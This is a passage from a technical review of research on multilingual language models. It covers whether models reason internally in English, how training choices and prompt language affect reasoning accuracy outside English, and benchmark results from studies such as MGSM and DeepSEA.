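The model determined the output language before the concept, and either could change without the other. Dumas and colleagues then averaged the vectors for one concept from prompts that named it in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the model more likely to produce the right Chinese word, whereas averaging would probably not have helped if each language had its own version of the concept. The same happened in five other models, including Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23.

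The averaging experiment is good evidence that languages share concepts in the model, and none of the five averaged words was English. But averaging would also work if the model turned all five words into the same English-like representation. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against separate concepts for each language than against a bias towards English. Wendler and colleagues' interpretation, that the model uses shared concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, fits both this result and the steering results.

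More recent papers also disagree. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models develop a small core of parameters not tied to any language. It also notes that some models now do better in other languages than in English on certain tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they think in English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the internal predictions of reasoning models develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match those for English, and interprets this as a sign of a reasoning pathway centred on English.

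The amount of English researchers find inside a model depends partly on their method. Bayazit and colleagues applied the ordinary logit lens and two other methods to the same vectors. The tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer so that its vectors resemble those of the last layer. The third method compares each vector with typical vectors for text in each language, without converting it into words. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. The ordinary lens isn't necessarily wrong, though. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final output could erase a real detour through English. No independent record of a model's internal language exists to check against, and Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method is closest to the truth.

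The English signal also appears in experiments that don't use the lens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied vectors from the good run into the bad one. In Gemma 3 4B, copying from a run with English output switched the bad run to English from about layer 16. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked as well, so the vector carried a language signal but no content at that layer. Content began to transfer at layer 17. Switches to languages other than English mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24, and rarely worked between close relatives such as Ukrainian and Russian. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first default to English, then take in the content, and later set the output language.

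### Internal language and accuracy

The internal language matters for a benchmark only if it affects how many answers are right. In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do better when their internal language stays consistent from layer to layer. They gave Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3 fill-in-the-blank questions on translation and on geography and culture, with 2,000 questions for each task and language setting. To disturb the internal language, they put passages in Japanese, Chinese or English before the question, filling between 20% and 100% of the model's maximum input length. They used the logit lens to calculate an inconsistency score, which is higher when predictions change sharply at layers where the main language switches. If consistency helps, accuracy should fall as this score rises, giving a correlation near −1.

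For English culture questions after English passages, the correlation between the inconsistency score and performance was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3 but +0.98 in Gemma 3. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that good performance doesn't always require a consistent internal language. The correlations are weak evidence, since each one for the culture questions rests on five passage lengths and Gemma's inconsistency score barely changed. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 also got no more than 2% of the Japanese and Chinese culture questions right, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate.

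As the English passages grew longer, Gemma's accuracy on English questions fell from 29% to 12%, even though its main internal language remained English. When Japanese passages came before English questions, LLM-jp-3's main internal language was Japanese at the two shortest lengths, where it got 15% and 11% right, and English at the other three, where it got 10%, 15% and 13% right. The internal language made no clear difference to accuracy on these short factual questions, but the results could be different for long mathematical reasoning.

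An English bias can also make a model's answers worse. When Zhong and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Japanese for the official language of "our country", it wrote the Japanese word for "English". Swallow and LLM-jp answered "Japanese".

An internal bias towards English might help explain why models often score higher in mathematics when they reason in English. A model that writes its steps in Japanese has to turn its internal concepts into Japanese and then read that Japanese back at the next step, and it could make an error in each conversion. This is a conjecture, because the logit lens doesn't measure how much the conversions lower scores. The English stage also appears even when an evaluator's prompt contains no English.

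Finding the right answer inside a model also doesn't prove that its score was too low. Qian and Scherrer also used reading-comprehension questions that a model got wrong in one language and right in another. When they copied the vector from the successful run into the failed one at layer 17 of Gemma 3, accuracy reached 71%, compared with 26% for a vector from an unrelated question. The copied vector already contained the answer, which the model had worked out from the version it could read better. The model could do the task, but it may never have understood the question in its weaker language. If so, the low score accurately measured its performance in that language.

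## Training experiments that change the reasoning language

Takase and Honda could not separate the effect of corpus share from that of post-training, because they compared released models whose developers had chosen both. Other researchers have trained models themselves and changed one training stage at a time. Post-training a model on reasoning examples in Swahili or Japanese should shrink the English advantage if post-training determines which language the model reasons in best. If corpus share determines it, the ranking of languages shouldn't change much.

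### Pre-training on controlled mixtures of languages

In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 31 small models on English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia articles. Each model had about 110 million parameters and a budget of 100 million tokens, the limit in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text. One model was trained on equal amounts of the three languages. For the other 30, a main language made up 50% to 90% of the text, and the rest was split equally between the other two.

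They then fitted a straight line that predicts the score in a language from that language's share. R² is the fraction of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. On tests taken straight after pre-training, R² was 0.50 for both English and Dutch and 0.52 for Chinese. On a second set of tests, taken after fine-tuning for each task, it was 0.37 for both English and Dutch and 0.14 for Chinese. The link between share and score may therefore weaken with further training, though the two sets also contain different tasks.

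The order of the training text explains some of the variation in scores that each language's share of the text does not. Hwang and colleagues trained half of their 30 models on all three languages throughout and started the other half on the main language alone. When English made up 80% of the text, starting with English alone lowered the Dutch score from 46.6 to 40.8 and the Chinese score from 44.4 to 40.2, even though the text was the same. They trained each model only once, so small differences between mixtures could be due to chance.

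At a larger scale, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each. Four of the models learned from a single language. A fifth learned from a mixture of 50% English and about 17% each of Spanish, French and Portuguese. These are their scores (%) on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions:

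| Language of the questions | English-only model | Model trained only on that language | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.6 | 67.6 | 62.8 |
| Spanish | 35.1 | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| French | 33.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Portuguese | 31.9 | 50.0 | 52.2 |

For Spanish, French and Portuguese, a sixth of the text worked about as well as all of it. That fits the s1 results, where a language seemed to need some minimum share and gained little beyond it. But the related languages probably helped each other, since the Spanish-only model scored 53.3% on the Portuguese questions, higher than the Portuguese-only model. Swahili would have no such relatives in most corpora.

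Janeiro and colleagues also controlled for content by translating an English corpus into Spanish and training one model on each version, with a separate tokenizer for each language. At 8 billion parameters, the English model scored 41.2% on the exam questions of MMLU and the Spanish model 37.8%. The gap narrowed to 42.1% against 41.7% when they scored each answer option by its most probable wording among several paraphrases. English kept a lead of 2.2 points on TriviaQA, where the model writes short factual answers. Most of the advantage that English text usually gives a model therefore seems to come from its content, at least in comparison with Spanish.

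None of these models wrote out any reasoning, so their results are evidence about what a model knows and how well it reads, but not about which language it should reason in.

### The same English post-training on different base models

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four different base models on the same 20,000 English reasoning examples. They tested the models under three conditions: English questions with English reasoning (En-Only), questions in another language with English reasoning (En-CoT), and questions in another language with reasoning in that language (Target-CoT).

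The table shows accuracy (%) on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. The averages cover nine languages other than English.

| Base model | En-Only | En-CoT, average | Target-CoT, average | Target-CoT, Chinese | Target-CoT, Japanese | Target-CoT, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2 | 80.4 | 32.3 | 76.2 | 33.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 92.2 | 81.4 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 21.6 | 0.2 |
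| Qwen3 8B | 94.6 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 70.6 | 77.6 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6 | 74.4 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 32.8 | 40.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math is Qwen2.5 with further pre-training on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. This training raised the English-pivot average by one point but cut the native average by nearly 20 points. The native Chinese score fell from 76.2% to 39.8%. A model can evidently become worse at reasoning in a language after more pre-training on text in that language.

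Part of that fall comes from the scoring rule. Barua and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if at least 90% of its text was in the requested language, and the mathematics model often began in French or Afrikaans and then switched to English. But it seldom reached the right answer after switching, so a more lenient rule would not have raised its scores much.

Base models trained on more languages did better. Qwen3's training covered 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5, and Qwen3's native average was almost twice as high. Qwen3 also had twice as much pre-training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of languages.

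Qwen3's accuracy did not follow each language's share of its training corpus. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese is second only to English in that corpus, but the model solved 70.6% of the problems when it reasoned in Chinese (75.8% in another of the paper's tables), compared with 77.6% in Japanese, 77.4% in Thai and 89.2% in French. Gemma 3 did better in Swahili than in Japanese.

Larger models didn't remove the problem. On AIME, a demanding US mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.8 points lower on average with native reasoning than with English reasoning. In every language, its native reasoning scored no higher than a 7-billion-parameter version working entirely in English. On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions that need shorter reasoning, the difference was small for most languages, and Chinese and French reasoning beat English.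 Barua and colleagues think native reasoning breaks down over long chains. This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in subject.

### Post-training in the language itself

All of those models had learned to reason from mainly English examples. Barua and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,000 English examples and compared it with versions fine-tuned on translations of those examples, one for each language. Average accuracy with native reasoning on MATH-500 rose from 33.4% to 78.3%. With Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average gain was 16.5 points.

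Some of Qwen3's 45-point gain must come from answering in the requested language more often, because the version trained on English examples was more likely to answer in the wrong one. But that version still used the requested language in about 78% of its AIME answers, so wrong-language answers probably account for less than half of the gain. A thousand examples more than doubled the score while leaving the language's share of the training text almost unchanged, since Qwen3 was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens.

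Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, repeated the comparison with far more data. For each of five languages, including Swahili, they fine-tuned two copies of the Qwen3 8B base model on about 10 billion tokens. Both copies were trained on questions and answers in the target language, but one was trained to reason in that language and the other in English. They also trained a model on questions, reasoning and answers that were all in English.

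The table gives average scores (%) on five benchmarks covering school mathematics, AIME, graduate-level science, general knowledge and programming. The text below the table explains the swapped model.

| Language | English-only training, English reasoning | Native reasoning | Native reasoning, layers swapped | English-pivot reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 74.3 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 73.5 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
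| Spanish | 74.4 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 66.5 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 38.0 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

With matched training, native reasoning trailed English-pivot reasoning by only 1.9 to 3.5 points. Most of the gap came from AIME, where native reasoning trailed by 5 to 8 points for the first four languages and 12 for Swahili. On the school mathematics problems of MGSM, Swahili reasoning scored higher than English-pivot reasoning, at 93.2% against 89.7%.

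The Swahili row also shows how much a developer can misread a low score. The English-only model scored only 38.0%, even though it reasoned in English. Training on Swahili questions and answers, with the reasoning left in English, added 32.5 points. Moving the reasoning into Swahili then lowered the score by 3.5 points. Nearly all of the shortfall came from a lack of training on Swahili questions and answers, and an English prompt would not have revealed this.

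After this training, the Swahili model still read questions less well in Swahili than in English. With its reasoning in Swahili in both cases, it scored 72.4% on English questions and 67.0% on Swahili questions, although its fine-tuning had contained no English questions.

The remaining gap may be slightly too large, because the native-reasoning models learned from machine-translated examples, while the English-pivot models learned from the originals. A fixed number of tokens also holds fewer examples in Swahili, because the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. Lasbordes and colleagues ran the full comparison on only one base model, but a French trial on the smaller SmolLM3 gave consistent results.

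### Moving layers from the English model

Lasbordes and colleagues then looked for where in the model the English advantage lay. For each layer, they subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. They compared the resulting updates across the six models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged about 0.6 in the middle layers and was much lower near the input and output. Fine-tuning had changed the middle layers in much the same way regardless of the language.

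Replacing ten middle layers of the French model (layers 13 to 22, numbered from 0 to 35) with the same layers from the English-only model raised its average from 72.4% to 74.7% without further training. The model still reasoned in French, and the increase closed 89% of the gap to English-pivot reasoning. The same swap closed 83% of the gap for German, 60% for Swahili and all of it for Spanish.

The method was harder to apply to Chinese. Swapping ten layers made about 60% of the reasoning revert to English, so Lasbordes and colleagues swapped only eight, which closed 27% of the gap. They had chosen the layers by testing different ranges on the French benchmarks, so the French result may be slightly inflated.

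Layers from the German or Chinese model brought no such gain. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of the base model already work in a form close to English, as the logit-lens studies found, so English examples train them more effectively. But the German and Chinese models were trained on machine-translated reasoning, and poorer examples could also explain the result.

### Rewards for reasoning in a chosen language

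Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer receives a reward, mainly for being correct. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A developer can add a bonus for reasoning in a particular language.

Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, used GRPO to repair the damage from fine-tuning. They translated more than 2.5 million English reasoning examples into German, Italian, Spanish and French and fine-tuned two models that had previously reasoned only in English. They then applied GRPO with a bonus for the new language. The averages (%) over six benchmarks were:

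| Language | SmolLM3 3B: original | fine-tuned | after GRPO | OpenThinker3 7B: original | fine-tuned | after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

Fine-tuning moved between 73% and 97% of the output into the new language, and GRPO raised this to 100%. In German and Italian, both models ended at or above their original scores. In Spanish and French, GRPO recovered between 14% and 59% of the score lost in fine-tuning, although Gurgurov and colleagues describe this as most of it. Corpus share probably doesn't explain the difference between the two pairs, because all four languages have plenty of text. The same training settings may have suited some languages better than others.

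The German and Italian results are less impressive than they look. OpenThinker3's scores in mathematics and science stayed 3 to 4 points below the original's in both languages, and gains in reading and general knowledge made up the difference. Lasbordes and colleagues also object that the adapted models had more training than the originals. A version rewarded for reasoning in English might have gained more.

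In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic and mathematics puzzles in eleven languages. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for the right reasoning language. To compare reasoning languages, they gave the language bonus to one version of each model for reasoning in English and to another for reasoning in the language of the question.

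On the languages used in training, models scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher with the English bonus than with the native bonus, depending on the model. The lead was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. In a few cases the model kept reasoning in the question's language despite the English bonus. Its scores were then close to those with the native bonus, which suggests that the gain came from reasoning in English rather than from a side effect of the reward.

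These averages leave out many of the hardest cases. GRPO can only reinforce behavior that a model already shows occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues tried the native bonus for a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning was in that language. Most of the already post-trained models met this condition for Chinese but few, if any, other languages.

The language of the training questions mattered a great deal, as it did in the experiments of Lasbordes and colleagues. With the English bonus throughout, training on Swahili puzzles raised Swahili scores on the same kinds of puzzle by 32.2 points on average, compared with 17.3 points for training on English puzzles.

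GRPO also sometimes lowered scores in ways that the averages hide. The native bonus on Swahili puzzles pushed the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 well below its starting score on easy mathematics, while the English bonus improved it. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had this problem with Bengali but not with Swahili. Under the English bonus, the post-trained Qwen3 4B also lost 15.7 points on hard mathematics in the language it had trained on, averaged over the eleven languages. Training on English puzzles largely avoided such losses. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of these drops might not recur.

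### Initial fit and accuracy after training

If pre-training decides the best reasoning language, the language that suits a model best before post-training should also give the best results after it. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, tested this while holding the reasoning constant. They took about 7,200 correct English solutions to school mathematics problems and made two more versions of each, one fully translated into a target language (Korean, Chinese or German) and one mostly in English with the problem's key terms in the target language. The questions were always in the target language.

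They measured the initial fit by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means a better fit. The researchers then fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on each version of the solutions and tested the models on new problems.

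The English solutions had the best fit in five of the six combinations of model and language, and in the sixth the German translation fit slightly better. After training, the English solutions gave the best or joint best score in only four of twelve tests, while the mixed solutions did so in six. On the harder Korean problems, the mixed solutions had the worst fit for Qwen3 (a perplexity of 2.55, against 2.08 for English and 2.33 for Korean), but the model scored 40.8% after training on them, compared with 35.2% for English and 25.6% for Korean.

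Initial fit is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Perplexity per token is also only a rough measure of familiarity, because it depends on how the tokenizer splits each language. Still, the study gives little support to native reasoning. On the harder problems, the models trained on mixed solutions wrote almost entirely in English. Five of the 36 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, all for Qwen3 and none for Gemma 3. In all five, training on English or mixed solutions worked better than training on translated ones. The study did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

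### Pre-training and post-training as causes

Pre-training and post-training both affect which language a model reasons best in, and corpus share alone does not determine it. The strongest evidence is the 45-point gain in Qwen3's native reasoning from 1,000 translated examples, together with the same model's weak result for Chinese. Pre-training seems to limit what post-training can achieve with little training. GRPO cannot reward Swahili reasoning if a model never produces any, and 20,000 English examples left Qwen2.5 at 0.2% in Swahili.

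English kept a small average lead even when researchers matched the training. Poor translations can't fully explain this, because English also led under GRPO, in which models learn from their own reasoning. Some of the models in that study were base models with no post-training, so their preference for English probably came from pre-training. That preference may depend more on the language of the worked reasoning that developers now add to pre-training in large amounts than on the overall share of English text. If so, Jinnai's explanation that English leads because English reasoning data is abundant would apply to both pre-training and post-training.

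A developer can make a model of the size tested in these experiments, at most 12 billion parameters, reason in French, German, Spanish or Chinese with a loss of about 2 to 3 points on a broad set of tests and a larger loss on competition mathematics. In Swahili, the average loss is only slightly larger, but the loss on AIME is 12 points. The training takes about 10 billion tokens of fine-tuning for each language and risks unnoticed damage elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the same figures hold for larger frontier models.

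There is less evidence for Japanese because neither Lasbordes and colleagues nor Gurgurov and colleagues included it. Dobler and colleagues found a relatively small English lead for Japanese. The most informative experiment would start from a base model trained mainly on Japanese and fine-tune matched copies on reasoning that people or models originally wrote in either Japanese or English. If the copies trained on English reasoning still did better, the amount of Japanese in the base model's corpus would be unlikely to explain the difference.

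## Experiments that change only the prompt language

Anyone can reword a prompt, including the many evaluators who cannot retrain a model. Prompt experiments also make a simple comparison, because when the model and the questions stay the same, a change in the score must come from the prompt or from chance.

### The original MGSM experiment

Shi and colleagues made the first such comparison on MGSM in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*. They took the first 250 test problems from GSM8K, each needing two to eight steps to solve, and had them translated by native speakers who signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The answers stayed in Arabic numerals in every language.

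The prompt included up to six solved problems before the test problem, and the language of their solutions set the reasoning language. For native reasoning in German, each German problem came with a German solution that began "Schritt-für-Schritt-Antwort". For English-pivot reasoning, the same German problem came with an English solution that began "Step-by-Step Answer".

The published averages include the English originals, for which the two conditions are identical. Over the ten translated languages alone, the averages were:

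| Condition | GPT-3 (%) | PaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | 23.7 | 46.7 |
| English-pivot reasoning | 29.2 | 50.1 |
| Supplied translation (Google Translate) | 44.8 | 54.2 |

PaLM did better with English reasoning in eight of the ten languages. The gains were largest in Japanese (9.6 points) and Swahili (9.2), while scores fell by 3.2 points in Thai and 0.8 in Chinese.

Using English did not help in every part of the prompt. When Shi and colleagues kept the reasoning in English but replaced the example problems with English ones, PaLM's average over all eleven languages fell from 51.3% to 34.7%, and its Thai score fell from 49.6% to 17.2%. With examples in a mixture of six languages, the average was 48.7%. PaLM therefore seems to have needed examples of non-English problems solved in English, though the problems did not necessarily have to be in the test language.

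Newer models often do well without examples in the prompt. *DeepSEA* found that adding three examples lowered scores in mathematics and science, probably because the examples gave only answers, which made the models less likely to write out their reasoning.

### Self-translation

GPT-3 solved 0.4% of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in Telugu, 5.6% when it reasoned in English, and 42.8% when Google Translate first translated the problems into English. The last result shows that GPT-3 could do much of the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that GPT-3 could read Telugu, because the model received those problems in English.

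*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested self-translation, in which the model translates the question into English without outside help. The model received four sample sentences with their translations, translated each part of the question, and then answered using only its English version.

If the score rises, the model could already read the question well enough and solve it in English, but failed to combine the two skills when it answered directly. A translation from another system can't show this, because that system may have learned from text the model never saw.

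The experiments covered seven models and five tasks. The largest model, the 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA, averaged 43.1% when it answered directly and 46.6% with self-translation. Its largest gain was on XNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its score rose from 37.0% to 43.5% on that task, but only from 15.5% to 16.3% on MGSM.

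These gains are weak evidence that the model has much hidden ability. Guessing on XNLI would score about 33%, and the model went from barely above that to somewhat above it. Etxaniz and colleagues also used Google Translate to write the non-English prompts for some tasks in the direct condition, which they call suboptimal, so part of the gain may come from replacing a clumsy prompt.

Self-translation helped larger models more. In XGLM, a family of models trained on many languages, the average gain grew from 0.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.3 points at 7.5 billion. Among the largest models, high-resource languages gained more than low-resource ones. A separate translation system gave better results than self-translation, but the gap shrank as the models grew.

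Self-translation also has a disadvantage compared with English-pivot reasoning, because the model answers from its own translation alone and can't use the original question to correct a mistake in it. A model that reasons in English about a Japanese question still has the Japanese text in its prompt.

### Splitting the shortfall in two

Three scores are enough to divide a language's shortfall into the part that the prompt language recovers and the part that it doesn't:

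- E is the score on the English questions, with English reasoning.
- N is the score on the same questions in another language, with native reasoning.
- P is the score on those translated questions with English-pivot reasoning.

Then:

E − N = (P − N) + (E − P)

The left side is the whole shortfall. P − N is the recoverable gap, and E − P is what remains when the model reasons in English. For Japanese, the scores that Takase and Honda report on MGSM give:

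| Model | E | N | P | Shortfall (E − N) | Recoverable gap (P − N) | Remainder (E − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 77.6 | 87.2 | 18.0 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.2 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 11.2 | −4.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 75.6 | 81.2 | 20.4 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 53.2 | 58.8 | 26.8 | 5.6 | 21.2 |

Qwen3 recovers slightly more than half of its shortfall by reasoning in English, but Qwen2.5 does worse in English, so correcting its Japanese score in this way would lower it. An evaluator who assumes that English always helps will therefore sometimes make the comparison less fair.

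Qwen3's gain of 9.6 points amounts to 24 problems, and Qwen2.5's loss of 4.8 points to 12. If the two conditions were separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points for Qwen3 and 3.9 for Qwen2.5, so the Qwen3 gain is unlikely to be chance, but the Qwen2.5 loss could be. Small differences between runs add further uncertainty. Takase and Honda report two scores for Llama on the English originals, 78.8% and 80.0%, for what appears to be the same condition.

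Japanese was also the language in which Qwen3 gained the most. Averaged over all ten translated languages, the recoverable gap is much smaller:

| Model | Average shortfall | Recoverable gap | Remainder | Languages that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 11.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.4 | 1.7 | 13.7 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.3 | 2.6 | 8.7 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 | 10 of 10 |

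Reasoning in English recovers only about a tenth to a quarter of the shortfall in these four models, so the language of the reasoning can't be the main cause of their lower scores outside English.

The remainder can include several kinds of loss, such as misread questions and faulty translations in the test, and separating them takes other experiments. *DeepSEA* reports that some models misread the Ilocano word "lawas" in maths problems. It means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and the models began to reason about physical health. A model that makes this mistake will probably get the problem wrong whichever language it reasons in.

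The arithmetic also assumes that the model does best in English. LLM-jp scored 66.0% on the Japanese versions with native reasoning and 57.2% on the English originals, so it has no shortfall in Japanese to recover.

### Twelve Southeast Asian languages

*DeepSEA*, which Google researchers published in October 2026, extends the comparison to newer models and smaller languages. It treats Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource languages, and Malay, Cebuano, Javanese, Sundanese, Ilocano, Burmese, Khmer and Lao as low-resource ones. Professional translators translated the MGSM problems and 735 biology, chemistry and physics questions from IndoMMLU into the languages that lacked them.

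The main results come from a prompt that tells the model to reason in the language of the question. They are accuracies in percent:

| Model | English: maths | English: science | High-resource: maths | High-resource: science | Low-resource: maths | Low-resource: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 86.5 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 96.4 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 84.9 | 96.4 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 82.6 |
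| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 85.3 | 93.3 | 84.5 | 92.8 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 79.2 | 91.7 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 61.3 | 36.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 52.0 | 67.3 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 24.5 |

On these figures, an English prompt could improve the strongest models' scores in low-resource languages only slightly. In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 2.8 points lower in these languages than in English, or seven problems out of 250, and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 3.4 points lower. An English prompt can't recover more than these losses unless a model does better on the translated problems than on the English originals. Some of the remaining errors may come from inaccurate translations, since reviewers judged only about 91% of the maths translations they sampled to be accurate. Qwen2.5 7B loses 57 points, so prompt language could matter far more for it.

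A separate experiment compared two prompts. One gave instructions in English and asked for reasoning in English, while the other was written entirely in the question's language and asked for reasoning in that language. The English prompt did at least as well on both benchmarks, and its advantage was generally larger for low-resource languages. On the science questions, it noticeably improved the results of Gemma 3 12B and SEA-LION v4, a model adapted to Southeast Asian languages. *DeepSEA* shows these results in a bar chart without exact scores, so they can't be included in the calculations above.

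Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on the mathematics problems with either prompt, in both groups of languages. It may reason equally well in all of them, or the problems may be too easy to show a difference. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had already concluded that recent models saturate MGSM, at a time when OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89.3%. Barua and colleagues found that native reasoning lowered scores much more on competition problems than on easier questions, though in weaker models.

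The two prompts differ in both instruction language and reasoning language, so the experiment can't tell which of them caused the gains.

### Changing only the instructions

*Native vs Non-native Language Prompting* (Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) varied the language of the instructions given to three models, one of them built mainly for Arabic. The tests used 11 Arabic datasets, covering 11 tasks and about 9,700 items. On average, English prompts did best, followed by prompts that mixed English and Arabic, then Arabic prompts. Arabic prompts may still have done better on some tasks.

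A larger experiment shows that the effect of prompt language depends greatly on the model and on the rest of the prompt. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a previously fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post. They translated the instructions with GPT-4.1, had native or proficient speakers review the translations, and left the posts and claims unchanged.

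The table covers the 8,000 pairs in which the post and the claim share a language, across 20 languages. The scores are macro F1 (maximum 100), which weights the relevant and irrelevant classes equally. Each cell shows the score with English instructions, then the change when the instructions were in the post's language.

| Model | Question only | With a task description | With a description and ten examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
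|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 73.4 (−9.2) | 77.1 (+3.2) | 74.7 (+0.4) | 85.2 (−4.8) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4 (+1.6) | 55.5 (+10.9) | 72.7 (+0.8) | 52.4 (+5.6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 (−5.2) | 74.4 (+0.5) | 54.0 (+0.7) | 75.5 (−2.0) |

Native-language instructions lowered Qwen3's scores when the prompt contained only a short question, but raised them slightly when the prompt also described the task. Across all six models, they raised the average score by 2.0 points when the prompt included a description and by 1.2 when it also included examples. A short question in a language the model handles less well may not be enough for the model to identify the task, and a fuller explanation reduces that problem.

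Gemma did better with native instructions in every column, but its largest gains came where it scored very low with English instructions. Even after a gain of 10.9 points, it scored well below Qwen3 with the same kind of prompt. A gain from native instructions can therefore mean that the English prompt worked badly for that model.

The losses with step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret because native-language instructions to think step by step may also have moved the reasoning into that language. For the smaller Qwen3 8B, turning on its built-in reasoning mode reduced the loss on the bare question from 6.0 points to 2.5.

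In *Drivel-ology*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the best instruction language can differ between tasks on the same material. Their dataset contains more than 1,200 jokes and paradoxes in six languages. They gave the models instructions in either English or Mandarin, whatever the language of the text.

On a hard multiple-choice test of what each joke meant, Qwen3 8B scored 26.8% with English instructions and 19.1% with Mandarin ones. When it had to decide whether a text was this kind of joke, it scored 65.0% with English instructions and 78.8% with Mandarin ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that English suits complex reasoning and Mandarin suits direct comprehension. Qwen3 14B doesn't fit this pattern, because it scored slightly higher on the hard multiple-choice test with Mandarin instructions (47.9%) than with English ones (45.8%). Mandarin makes up just over a third of the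 dataset, so for most of the texts, these results don't compare English instructions with instructions in the text's own language.

*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) tested models on tasks that require software tools, varying the language of the user's request separately from the language of the tool descriptions. Changing the request from English to Arabic lowered accuracy the most, and tasks with 80% to 90% accuracy in English often fell to between 40% and 60%. Changing the tool descriptions to Arabic lowered accuracy slightly less. An evaluator could avoid the loss from Arabic tool descriptions by keeping them in English, but any test of Arabic requests would still include the loss from the requests.

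### Translating parts of the prompt

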